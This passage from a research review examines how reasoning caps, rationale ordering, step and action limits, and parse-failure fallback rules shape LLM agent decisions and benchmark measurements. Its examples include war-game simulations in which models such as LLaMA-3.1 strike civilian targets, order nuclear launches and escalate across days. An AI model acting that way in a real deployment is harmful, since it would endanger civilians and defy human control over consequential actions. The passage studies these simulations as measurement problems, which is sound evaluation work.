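The best argument for a cap is that some models can't stop reasoning by themselves. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) gave seven small open-weight models 32,000 tokens for each programming task. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses used all 32,000 tokens without producing any code. Of the responses that ran out this way, 94% contained a loop, in which the model kept repeating the same passage.

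The researchers then forced a transition from reasoning to writing code. If a model was still reasoning after a set number of tokens, the software inserted the marker that ends the trace, and the model wrote its code with the remaining tokens. This raised the average accuracy of one Nvidia model, OpenCodeReasoning-7B, by almost 20 points. Three other models also did better than with unlimited reasoning. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model had needed about 300,000 tokens for each correct answer, but needed 61,000 with the best transition point.

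Unlike an ordinary cap, a forced transition leaves room for the answer, and it does little damage if it comes late enough. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% contained no loop, so long reasoning does not by itself show that a model is stuck. On the harder programming problems, several models kept improving as the transition came later. Qwen3-32B gained 25 and 30 points from reasoning on two sets of competition problems. Results at the best transition points look somewhat better than they should, because Twist and colleagues picked those points after seeing the results.

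Telling the models to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens was much less effective. The share of responses that exceeded this limit fell from 36% to 22% for OLMo 3 7B and changed far less for most of the other models.

Overthinking can also cause errors when a model is not in a loop. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that reach the correct answer, keep reasoning and then abandon it. This happened more often when they wrote out an answer than when they chose from a list. Stopping an agent's reasoning early may therefore help less when it chooses from a fixed list of actions than when it writes a free-form answer.

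### Extra reasoning in agents

Extra reasoning seems to stop helping agents beyond a certain point. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares an agent's results at different effort settings. Going from low to high effort raised its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4% and used 0.99 million more tokens across the test. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million with no measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change. With reasoning turned off, the agent used 1.48 million more tokens than at low effort and did slightly worse, possibly because an agent that doesn't plan takes more steps to finish.

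The strongest models may rarely reach a cap. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a test of interactive visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra had the best results and used 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32.0% of the time. The weaker models reasoned for almost as long on easy puzzles as on hard ones. The comparison shows that a cap copied from one model can be far too low or needlessly high for another, though limiting Kimi K3 to 319 tokens would not give it Astra's ability.

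Long reasoning can't make up for a weak model. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) tested an agent built on small models. The agent scored at most 12.1% on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, despite long reasoning traces and more tool use.

### Setting a cap

A cap is most useful as a safeguard, set well above the length the model normally needs. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) reports 45,000 responses from three models under a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 reached it, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition, so a cap at that level stops runaway responses and almost never affects a decision. Halving the cap would have cut off only seven correct answers.

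A lower cap makes sense when the model does nearly as well without the reasoning it loses, or when a decision is worth less than the tokens. The break-even formula can then help the developer choose between reasoning under the cap and turning the trace off. Nie and colleagues predicted accuracy under different caps from samples of 50 questions, with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

A developer can't calculate the break-even share for the war game because its choices have no answer key. The developer can still count how many traces finish under the cap and how often the capped and uncapped agents choose different actions on the same briefing. Two uncapped runs will also sometimes differ, so only disagreement above that rate is evidence that the cap changed the decision.

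## How asking for a short reason changes the choice

Many agent tasks have no action that can be marked right or wrong. When a model picks a trade deal over a military exercise, or a sure payment over a gamble, the choice shows only a preference. Experimenters can still test whether a rationale field affects such choices by giving the model the same options with and without the field, or by moving the field from before the choice to after it. If the choice stays the same, the field probably just records the decision.

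Asking for a reason can change a choice even when the reason comes after it, because the request is in the prompt, which comes before both.

### Gambles with and without an explanation

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles. They built all their questions from three pairs.

| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
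|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a 33% chance | 96 with a 34% chance | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 5,000 with an 80% chance | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 7 with a 10% chance | 4 with a 20% chance | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses instead of gains, with the options swapped, and as a list of past payoffs instead of stated odds. (The "DH gap" in the title is the difference between choosing from a description and choosing from such a history.) The prompt asked for only the letter of the chosen option, the letter with a brief one-sentence explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Every model answered each question ten times.

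Ge and colleagues measure rationality by comparing a model with an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Let *p<sub>m</sub>(x)* be the share of runs in which model *m* picks a given option in situation *x*, and let *p<sub>e</sub>(x)* be 1 if the imaginary chooser would pick that option and 0 if not. The score is the correlation between the two over all situations:

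$$\text{Cor}(p_m,p_e)=\frac{\sum_x \bigl(p_m(x)-\bar p_m\bigr)\bigl(p_e(x)-\bar p_e\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_x \bigl(p_m(x)-\bar p_m\bigr)^2\,\sum_x \bigl(p_e(x)-\bar p_e\bigr)^2}}$$

A high score means that the model's choices follow changes in the payoffs, but the model can still often choose the worse option. For example, a model that took the better option in exactly 60% of runs in every situation would score a perfect 1.

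Asking for a one-sentence explanation raised the scores of most conversational models (those without special training in mathematical reasoning), but asking for a mathematical one often lowered them again. Ge and colleagues suggest that these models only become wordier when asked for a calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, since both kinds of explanation moved it away from the payoff-maximising choice.

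Reasoning models changed their choices less, though not uniformly. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable across the three prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern of the conversational models. Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed only when the prompt asked for mathematics. The stable models' results are consistent with the idea that a visible rationale matters less when a model has already reasoned in its trace. But Ge and colleagues capped each output at 1,024 tokens and excluded invalid answers from the choice rates, so longer explanations may also have affected which answers were included.

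The study does not show whether the explanation itself changed the choice, because Ge and colleagues did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards. They asked for "'A' or 'B' plus one brief sentence", which a model could easily take as an instruction to give the letter first. If it did so, the effect would come from the request alone.

A higher score also doesn't always mean a better decision. Someone who takes the certain 3,500 gives up 500 on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, which many people would call sensible. In the first pair, the "irrational" choice lowers the average payoff by 0.36. The choices of the 360 people who answered questions from the same set had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff-maximiser's, partly because the pairs were designed to bring out departures from payoff maximisation.

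### A housing survey in three formats

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, varied the order directly. They had models answer an American survey about affordable housing as residents with a given party and housing status, such as a Republican who rents. The main questions were whether the resident would support a project, and whether they would vote for it in a referendum, if it were either an eighth of a mile or two miles from their home. Answers ranged from 1 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more support.

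Three open-weight models answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief reason, and a brief reason followed by the choice. Each set had four questions, so for each model, each format with a reason was compared with the choice alone 360 times.

| Model | Same answer as direct choice, reason last | Same answer as direct choice, reason first | Average shift, reason last | Average shift, reason first |
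|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | +0.014 | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.044 | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.003 | −0.356 |

Some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between runs, and the reason-last column shows roughly how much. Gemma's choices hardly changed when the reason came last, so nearly all of the 35% that changed with the reason first must be due to that order. Phi's choices differed from its direct choices a fifth of the time even with the reason last, so putting the reason first accounts for about nine percentage points of its disagreement.

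Phi's average answer barely changed because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. When Phi gave its reason before its choice, 15.3% of its choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

When the reason came first, all three models mentioned distance more often in it, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Phi had the largest increase, but its average support hardly fell, which weakens the case that writing about distance made the models less willing to accept a nearby project. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the contents of the reasons caused the changes.

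The agreement figures measure how well each format's answers match direct choice, not how close they come to real residents' choices. An answer that differs from direct choice could be more realistic or less.

### Putting the answer first

An earlier paper, *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024), started from a well-known error of the time, in which several models answered that 9.11 was greater than 9.9 and then gave reasons for it. Xie asked four models multiple-choice questions with known answers from four benchmarks, once with the answer first and once with the reasoning first. The two answers matched on 66% to 90% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

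Neither order was better on every test. Putting the reasoning before the answer raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 76.4% to 82.1%, but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, from 69.0% to 65.6%. GPT-4o-mini's answers to 22% of a set of logic questions differed between the two orders, though its accuracy changed by only 1.5 points.

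One TruthfulQA question asks when to watch out for vampires. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered before reasoning, it correctly chose the option that vampires aren't real. When it reasoned first, it acknowledged that they are fictional, but then worked through the folklore and chose "at night". Writing a reason first can therefore lead a model away from a good answer, and the same could happen to an agent if its rationale dwells on one feature of a briefing.

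*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the other direction. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a single question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt instructing it to go through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs of a follow-up test. Jo then put the same four steps inside the prompt of an interview-coaching product, which runs to over 60 lines and includes the instruction to "lead with specifics". Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, with 20 runs each.

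Jo blames the order, with the answer coming before the reasoning. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, noticed that the car had to be at the wash, and then recommended driving. An agent whose schema puts the action first would have committed to walking before it reached that correction.

The main runs support this explanation less well than the example does. Jo also checked whether each response recognised that the car must be at the wash. None of the 20 responses with the first profile did, and seven of the 20 with the second did. If the model had reasoned correctly but only after answering, more responses should have recognised this. The early answer may have biased the reasoning that followed, but the long prompt also set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps. Because the whole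 prompt changed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of order from the effects of length and competing instructions.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, changed only the order of two short questions in a task. The models read general rules about made-up objects, then a series of updates that could confirm or overturn a conclusion. After each update, a model answered in one word whether the conclusion still held, and then in another whether the update had strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect. The second answer works like a very short rationale because it names the update's effect on the conclusion.

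When six models repeated the test with this label first, five became worse at recognising updates that weakened the conclusion. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on such updates fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. The sixth model, Gemma-4-E4B, improved from 0% to 34.9%.

Giving the label first did not help the models change their minds either. In the original order, Qwen3-32B was 67.0 points more accurate on updates that confirmed its belief than on those that contradicted it. With the label first, the gap was 81.6 points. Gemma-4-MoE went from no gap to 25.9 points, while Gemma-4-31B stayed at about eight. (The comparison is not exact, because an update counts as confirming or contradicting according to the model's own previous answer, and those answers differed between the runs.)

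These results count against the rule that a reason should always come before the decision. A model has to work out whether a conclusion still holds before it can say whether an update weakens it, and a single word leaves no room to do that. When Qwen3-32B could write a reasoning trace, its gap in the original order was only 0.8 points.

### Rationale fields in agent tasks

Agents often have to decide whether to act. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group when one preference is unknown. If the same apartment is best whatever that preference is, the agent should act. If the preference could change the choice, it should ask, and if no apartment meets the requirements, it should propose relaxing a requirement. The tasks came in matched pairs, where the agent should act in one task and ask or propose relaxing a requirement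 in the other.

With the original prompt, GPT-6 Astra got both decisions right in 76.7% of pairs. When the prompt spelled out what the JSON had to contain for each kind of decision, the share rose to 98.3%. Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved. Parse failures cannot explain Astra's gain, since all its outputs were readable under both prompts. Fully correct responses increased further when the models were also asked to supply evidence. This is good evidence that the required fields can affect a recent frontier model's decisions, in this case for the better. But the longer instructions may also have made the task clearer, so filling in the fields may not account for all of the gain.

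*When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) compares single-token answers with generated JSON in company workflows. On 89 cases where the policy required a tool call, a model with reasoning off made the call 62.9% of the time when it answered with a single token and 50.6% when it generated JSON. With reasoning on, both figures were above 93%. The difference nearly disappeared when the same scenarios were presented in another way, so the paper does not attribute it to the format.

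In another experiment, *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether emotional stories sway models that approve or deny requests, and whether the effect is larger when the models explain themselves in free text than when they answer in JSON. Across eight models and nine scenarios, the stories shifted decisions by −0.8% with free text and −0.5% with JSON, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. Explaining the decision therefore did not make the models noticeably easier to sway. The models could still have approved different requests in the two formats, because these figures measure only how much the stories changed decisions within each format.

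The strongest demonstration that text before an action can control it comes from driving. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a driving model's reasoning with a wrong version and kept the camera image the same. The model followed the planted reason even though the image contradicted it, and its navigation score (F1, which combines missed and mistaken commands) fell from 72.1% to 11.8%. A planted error is much larger than the usual variation in a model's own reasons, so the result is weaker evidence of how much reasons normally affect actions.

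Lin and colleagues also trained models to choose first and explain afterwards. These models did better at driving and at handling objects with a robot arm than both models that reasoned first and models that gave no reasons. The training differed as well as the order, so a developer can't expect the same gain from swapping two fields in a schema. Weaker models still benefited from reasoning first.

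### What the order of the text can prove

Researchers sometimes treat the order in which a model writes its reasoning and its choice as evidence about what caused the choice. In the nuclear-crisis simulation of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a model writes a reflection and a forecast, then receives both word for word when it chooses its action. The paper argues that the model cannot "peek ahead" to its decision while it is reasoning. The model therefore cannot have written its reasons to fit an action it had already written down, but it may have settled on the action before it began the reflection.

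Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found signs of such early choices in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model would call a tool. In some cases the probe could do this before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the decision the other way, the choice flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

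In other tests, the decision formed during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) applies probes to a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene. For most of the reasoning, the probe predicted the decision about as well as a text-only baseline, and it became accurate near the end. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents committed to an action about halfway through their reasoning in the median case. The preferred action changed between consecutive checkpoints 13.3% of the time early on and 1.9% of the time near the end. All these models wrote reasoning traces, which give a decision much more text in which to form than a 30-word rationale does.

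A reason written after an action cannot have caused that action in the same turn. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), agents answer first so that the wording of their reasons cannot bias the choice, which then depends only on the prompt. However, the prompt still includes the request for a reason, which could itself affect the choice, and a model with a reasoning trace may already have drafted its justification there before answering.

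A reason written after an action can still affect the next turn if the pipeline keeps it in the history. Suppose Purple attacks Orange on Monday and then explains that Orange "only responds to force". If Tuesday's prompt includes that sentence, it may make a second attack more likely, even though it didn't influence the first. The war game avoids this because its daily briefing leaves out private reasoning. A developer could measure the effect in an agent that keeps its full history by rerunning Tuesday many times with Monday's explanation deleted but the record of the attack left in place.

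## How limits on actions and steps change what agents do

A limit on steps or actions can stop an agent before it finishes. If the prompt mentions the limit, the agent may also plan differently from the start. The limit also determines how many actions an evaluator can count, which matters most in the war games, where researchers use these counts to describe how violent a model is.

### Running out of steps

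In *EpiBench*, Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested research agents with limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. The agents had to find scientific papers, read particular figures and tables in them, and answer a chain of questions, usually four to six. An attempt succeeded only if every answer was right. An agent that ran out of calls got one last response to sum up its findings and answer.

The success rate rose when the limit went from 5 to 10 calls and barely changed from 10 to 15. Failures from hitting the limit fell sharply with the first increase and only slightly with the second. The 5-call limit evidently stopped agents that were still collecting evidence. With a limit of 10, most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as misreading a chart or not reusing something found earlier, and extra calls did not fix those.

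Dong and colleagues normally turned off the agents' tools for the last question, which draws on all the evidence, so the agents had to work from memory. Allowing tools on that question raised success substantially.

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, varied the number of turns together with the number of tool calls per turn. Their agent searched the web to answer 100 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. When it reached the turn limit, it had to answer using what it had found so far. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of turns used in brackets.

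| Calls per turn | Limit of 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% (9.7) | 55% (20.3) | 60% (31.9) | 66% (45.7) |
| 3 | 48% (9.2) | 68% (16.0) | 66% (21.0) | 68% (23.8) |
| 5 | 53% (9.1) | 65% (15.6) | 64% (18.4) | 60% (19.9) |
| 8 | 56% (10.0) | 67% (13.4) | 65% (15.7) | 63% (15.2) |

Making several calls at once helped most when turns were scarce. With 100 turns the advantage was gone, and differences of a few points mean little on 100 questions. For roughly the same total number of calls, calls in sequence worked better than calls in the same turn. The agent answered 66% of the questions with one call in each of 46 turns, but only 53% with five calls in each of about nine turns. An agent that sees each result can use it to choose the next search. The longer limit also let the agent spend more turns on the harder questions, so the gap is not due only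 to the order of the calls.

### Planning within a limit

In the nuclear-crisis games of *AI Arms and Influence*, nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn maximum. Twelve others ended at an announced turn, between the 12th and the 20th, and territorial control then decided the winner. The paper reports that the same models behaved dramatically differently in the two groups, and attributes this to the announced deadline. But the two groups also used different crises, so the comparison cannot isolate the deadline's effect.

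To plan within a limit, an agent has to estimate the resources the rest of its task will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They first set no limit and recorded the models working on box-pushing puzzles, searches, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording and, after every turn, required the model to give a range for the resources still needed or declare the task impossible.

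In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that ended in failure, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at estimating (about 0.35). On the search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (75.8% against 71.1%), but its estimated ranges contained the true cost less often (23.1% against 36.5%).

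The warnings were still useful. Stopping a run once the model declared it impossible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models were judging runs made without a limit, so these results show how well they predict resource use but don't show how they act as a limit approaches.

A developer can also show the agent a running count of the tool calls it has used and has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduces a tracker that adds this count for each tool to the prompt at every round. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Allowing more calls did not by itself improve a search agent, but showing large models the count could help if they also had strategies for planning and checking.

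Stating the number of remaining steps did little on its own to help the two small models that Lamb and colleagues tested, versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was AppWorld, where an agent carries out requests by writing Python code that calls the interfaces of various apps. The prompt gave the total and remaining steps at every turn, but the untrained models completed only 19% and 37% of tasks within a 36-step budget.

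Training that gave agents no reward when they overspent improved both their success within the budget and their compliance with it, including on budgets they had not seen in training. Agents that lost a point for overspending, even if they solved the task, generally kept to the budget most reliably, but their success within the budget averaged 6.0 points below that of the best method. The shortfall was 3.3 points for agents that earned nothing when they overspent, and 7.6 points for agents whose training runs were always stopped at the limit. One likely reason for the larger shortfall is that stopped agents never learn from what happens after they overspend.

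Ordinary training can make an agent dependent on a generous limit. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing whole tasks. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Version of the model | 25% of the full turn limit | 50% | 75% | 100% |
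|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| Trained with the full limit | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| Trained with varied limits | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

The conventionally trained model beat the original by almost ten points when it had all its turns, but did eleven points worse when it had a quarter of them. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to what the training teaches. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, identical situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the programming cases, but did so in 67.3% after a deliberately inserted mistake. It had become better at recovering from errors, which takes turns. That skill is less useful to an agent whose actions nobody can undo, such as one that launches strikes or transfers money.

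### What the limit counts

How an agent responds to a limit also depends on what the limit counts. Suppose an agent has to check three calendars and then book a room, which takes four API calls. The agent can put all four in one block of code, which counts as a single step. This helps it stay within a limit on steps but not a limit on calls, because the block still makes four calls.

Lamb and colleagues observed this kind of packing on AppWorld. With a budget of ten steps, three of their trained 9-billion-parameter agents made about 1.9 calls per step. With 32 steps, they made 1.5 to 1.6. An agent trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever the budget, although its prompt also advised combining calls. When the budget limited calls instead of steps, the number of calls the trained agents made varied much more with the difficulty of the task than with the size of the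 budget.

Packing calls into one block of code saves steps but gives the model fewer chances to reconsider. The code can pass one result to the next call, but the model doesn't read any results until the whole block has run. If the second calendar shows an unexpected conflict, the code may book the room before the model sees it. A tight step limit can therefore make an agent commit to more actions at a time, even if the developer added the limit for safety.

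### Three actions a day

In Drinkall's air-war simulation, six agents can each take up to three actions a day besides messages for 14 days, so a run can contain at most 252 such actions. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 0.90. LLaMA's average is about 1.4% of the maximum, and a larger share of the actions its agents actually took if they took fewer than the limit allowed. About a third of the LLaMA runs had no strikes on civilian targets, so the rest averaged about five.

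This measure is a count per run, so it depends on how many actions the limit allows. For example, an agent might rank five actions in the same order each day: strike an airbase, strike a missile site, deepen an alliance, impose sanctions and bomb a city. Under a limit of three actions a day, the bombing would never appear in the data, but under a limit of five, the same agent would bomb a city every day.

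Using shares instead of counts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose another agent bombs one city a day and uses its remaining actions for patrols. Civilian strikes make up a third of its actions under a limit of three actions a day and a tenth under a limit of ten, though it bombs the same number of cities.

The limit also makes very different actions compete. In Drinkall's simulation, opening formal peace talks takes a place that could have gone to a strike. With few places, an agent might drop its mildest or most extreme measures, so a tighter limit could make the recorded behaviour look either more or less violent. The list of actions also matters, because half of the 30 are strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression.

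Messages don't count toward the action limit, so an agent can threaten or reassure every other nation and still carry out three strikes. If messages counted, it would sometimes have to choose between warning an opponent and attacking it.

The exemption can also change which model looks more violent. Rivera and colleagues report violent actions both as counts and as percentages of all actions submitted. In their neutral scenario, which starts without a conflict, GPT-3.5 took 11.4 violent non-nuclear actions per run and Llama-2-Chat took 6.0. But these made up a smaller share of GPT-3.5's actions (2.00%) than of Llama-2-Chat's (2.58%), because GPT-3.5 submitted many more actions overall.

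The published figures imply about 580 actions per run for GPT-3.5, 240 for Llama-2-Chat and 760 for GPT-4. With eight nations and 14 days, a limit of three actions per nation per day allows only 336. Rivera and colleagues did not strictly enforce this limit, but they report that the models mostly kept to it, so much of the excess probably consists of messages. If so, sending more messages lowers a model's percentage of violent actions even when it makes just as many attacks.

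Their escalation score also depends on the limit. It adds up points for each nation's actions on a given day, from −2 for a de-escalating action to 60 for a nuclear one. With a limit of three actions, the maximum is 180, and a limit of six would double it.

The length of the simulation has a similar effect. The share of LLaMA-3.1's runs that included a civilian strike on a given day averaged 6.7% over the first four days and 47.3% over the last five. A simulation that ended after four days would have made the model look far safer. The increase may come from the worsening war, but the agents may also be responding to the approaching end, since the daily prompt gives the current day and the total of 14. Drinkall's design cannot separate the two explanations, but changing only the announced length would help.

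### Limited behaviour as evidence about a model

These limits have good practical justifications. Drinkall allowed three actions per turn to contain computing costs while still collecting enough strikes to analyse. A common limit also gives every model the same number of opportunities to act. Without one, models differ greatly in how much they do. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events day by day and scores agents' forecasts, sets no limit on actions. GPT 5.5 took about 4,000 per run and performed best, while some open-weight models kept skipping to the next day until the researchers prompted them to keep acting. In a war game without a limit, differences in strikes per run could mostly reflect how active each model is. But a limit hides differences in activity, which would matter if someone deployed the same models without one.

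An action limit also restricts how many actions an agent can take before a person has a chance to step in, but it doesn't limit the harm each one can cause. Drinkall assigns 5 expected civilian casualties to a strike on a bridge and 221 to a strike on a residential area, yet each counts as one action toward the limit.

The figure of 3.47 strikes therefore applies to LLaMA-3.1 when it has three actions a day, unlimited messages, 14 days and a list in which half the actions are strikes. It does not measure the model's general disposition to attack civilians. Comparing models under the same limit is safer, but their ranking may still change under another limit, as it did for the programming agents that Zhu and colleagues trained.

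None of these experiments varies only the maximum number of consequential actions an agent may take per turn. Lin, Liew and colleagues come closest, since they changed the number of tool calls per turn while keeping the turn limit fixed. But their prompt sets a quota, not just a maximum. For example, it tells the agent to make three or four calls if it needs any. The calls also only gather information, so an unnecessary one only wastes money.

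Drinkall lists the number of actions among the settings that further tests should vary. A direct test would run the same scenario with limits of one, three and six actions and with no limit, then compare the number of civilian strikes and the ranking of the models. Repeating the test with messages counted towards the limit would show how much their exemption matters.

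## What pipelines do when an output cannot be parsed

A war game's count of strikes includes only the actions that its pipeline could parse and execute. When a nation's output cannot be parsed, the pipeline applies a fallback rule to that turn, so the results depend partly on the rule. Even a low failure rate adds up across agents and days. If eight nations each failed on 2% of their turns, and failures were independent, about 15% of days and about 90% of 14-day runs would include at least one failure.

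### Kinds of failure

Constrained decoding prevents some failures and has no effect on others. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | Does constrained decoding prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | Purple leaves out a bracket or writes a sentence before the JSON | Yes |
| Cut-off object | Purple's output hits the token cap halfway through the action list | No |
| Missing field | Purple gives a rationale but no actions | Yes, if the schema makes the field required |
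| Wrong schema | Purple sends a message when the pipeline expects an action | Yes, if the request carries the right schema |
| Illegal action | Purple orders a strike with a unit it has already lost | Only if the schema leaves out that unit |
| No answer | The model refuses, or the server fails | No |

JSON mode is weaker because it rules out only invalid syntax. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, encountered wrong-schema failures in a Stag Hunt, a game in which four players earn the most if all hunt the stag. The players first broadcast a word and then choose an action. Some models answered the action prompt in the broadcast format, which is valid JSON.

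Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play Texas Hold'em against each other and asked for a JSON object with an action and an amount. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes returned an object without an action. DeepSeek V4 Pro once wrote "raises" instead of "raise".

Illegal actions are the hardest to prevent with a schema because the legal actions change from turn to turn. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two models fight a war on a board that is mostly hidden from them. About 58% of their illegal actions came from mistakes about the hidden areas or the current state of the board, such as giving orders to a destroyed unit. A developer could rebuild the schema every turn to allow only legal actions. In poker this would reveal little, because the prompt already lists the legal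 actions. In Ricci's game it would do part of the model's work, since keeping track of the board is one of the abilities the game tests.

### Fallback rules in recent studies

Three other studies used quite different rules. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026) had panels of 50 agents estimate a time of day in one task and score a short text in another, revising their estimates after seeing their neighbours' estimates. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing only the name on a profile changes a hiring, lending or medical decision.

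| Study | What happens after a failure | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | Up to ten tries, then the agent cooperates | No parse failures in the main model |
| Hirota and colleagues | Retries, then the agent's previous estimate | Clock task: 0 to 3.18% on average, depending on the condition, and 37.87% in one trial. Scoring task: 23 of 135 trials with no usable observations |
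| Rong and colleagues | Up to 60 attempts if unreadable; an illegal action becomes a call, or a fold if calling is illegal | Retry count logged for every decision; 55 retries in one published case |
| El Mir and colleagues | One re-prompt, then exclusion of the round | No count of exclusions |
| Morla and colleagues | An empty decision, filled by a later run | Three decisions recovered this way |
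| Ricci | Malformed JSON is retried; illegal actions are dropped | 58% of illegal actions due to hidden areas or the state of the board |

The cooperative default could have strongly affected the Prisoner's Dilemma results. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report as a main finding that cooperation among the agents starts high, falls and then levels off, as it did among human players. They also found that formatting errors, when they occurred, were much more frequent in the first round. A default of cooperation applied mostly in that round would produce an early decline on its own. The main results are not affected because Llama 4, the model used for them, had no parse failures. The comparison of nine models is less secure, since any parse failure by one of the other eight would have counted as cooperation.

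Carrying the previous estimate forward makes an agent look more settled than it may be. In the clock task, Hirota and colleagues left a failed turn out of that agent's own statistics, but its neighbours still saw and reacted to the old estimate. When the researchers counted the carried-forward estimates too, none of their main classifications changed, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how they counted the failures. Nobody can know what the agents would have answered if the requests had succeeded.

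The scoring task lost far more data. Hirota and colleagues got no usable observations from 23 trials (17% of the total). They excluded four more for long gaps or missing answers at critical points, then replaced those four. The 112 trials they analysed contain no fallbacks, but they leave out a fifth of the original trials. The paper does not separate server failures from unreadable outputs, so the 17% is not a parse-failure rate.

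In poker, turning an illegal action into a call is closer to a correction than to an arbitrary default, but it still affects both quantities that Rong and colleagues measure: how often a model chooses to enter a hand and how often it raises before the first shared cards appear. An illegal raise at that stage is recorded as a call, which counts as entering the hand but not as raising, so a model that often tried to raise when it couldn't would look less aggressive than it was.

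Dropping illegal actions can hide what a model was willing to do. A nuclear launch in Ricci's game requires a working silo, enough uranium and a known location for the enemy base. If any is missing, the game rejects the order. A count of launches therefore leaves out failed attempts, although a model that orders a launch without enough uranium has shown the same willingness to use the weapon as one whose launch succeeds.

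Morla and colleagues filled gaps with outputs from a later run, which works well because each of their decisions is a separate request. In a war game, the other nations have already reacted to a day's events by the time anyone notices that one nation's output for that day is missing, so the developer would have to rerun the game from that day.

### How a default changes the recorded rate

Let *f* be the share of outputs that fail, *r* the rate of some action among the readable outputs, and *d* the rate at which the fallback rule supplies that action. The recorded rate is then

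$$r_{\text{recorded}} = (1-f)\,r + f\,d$$

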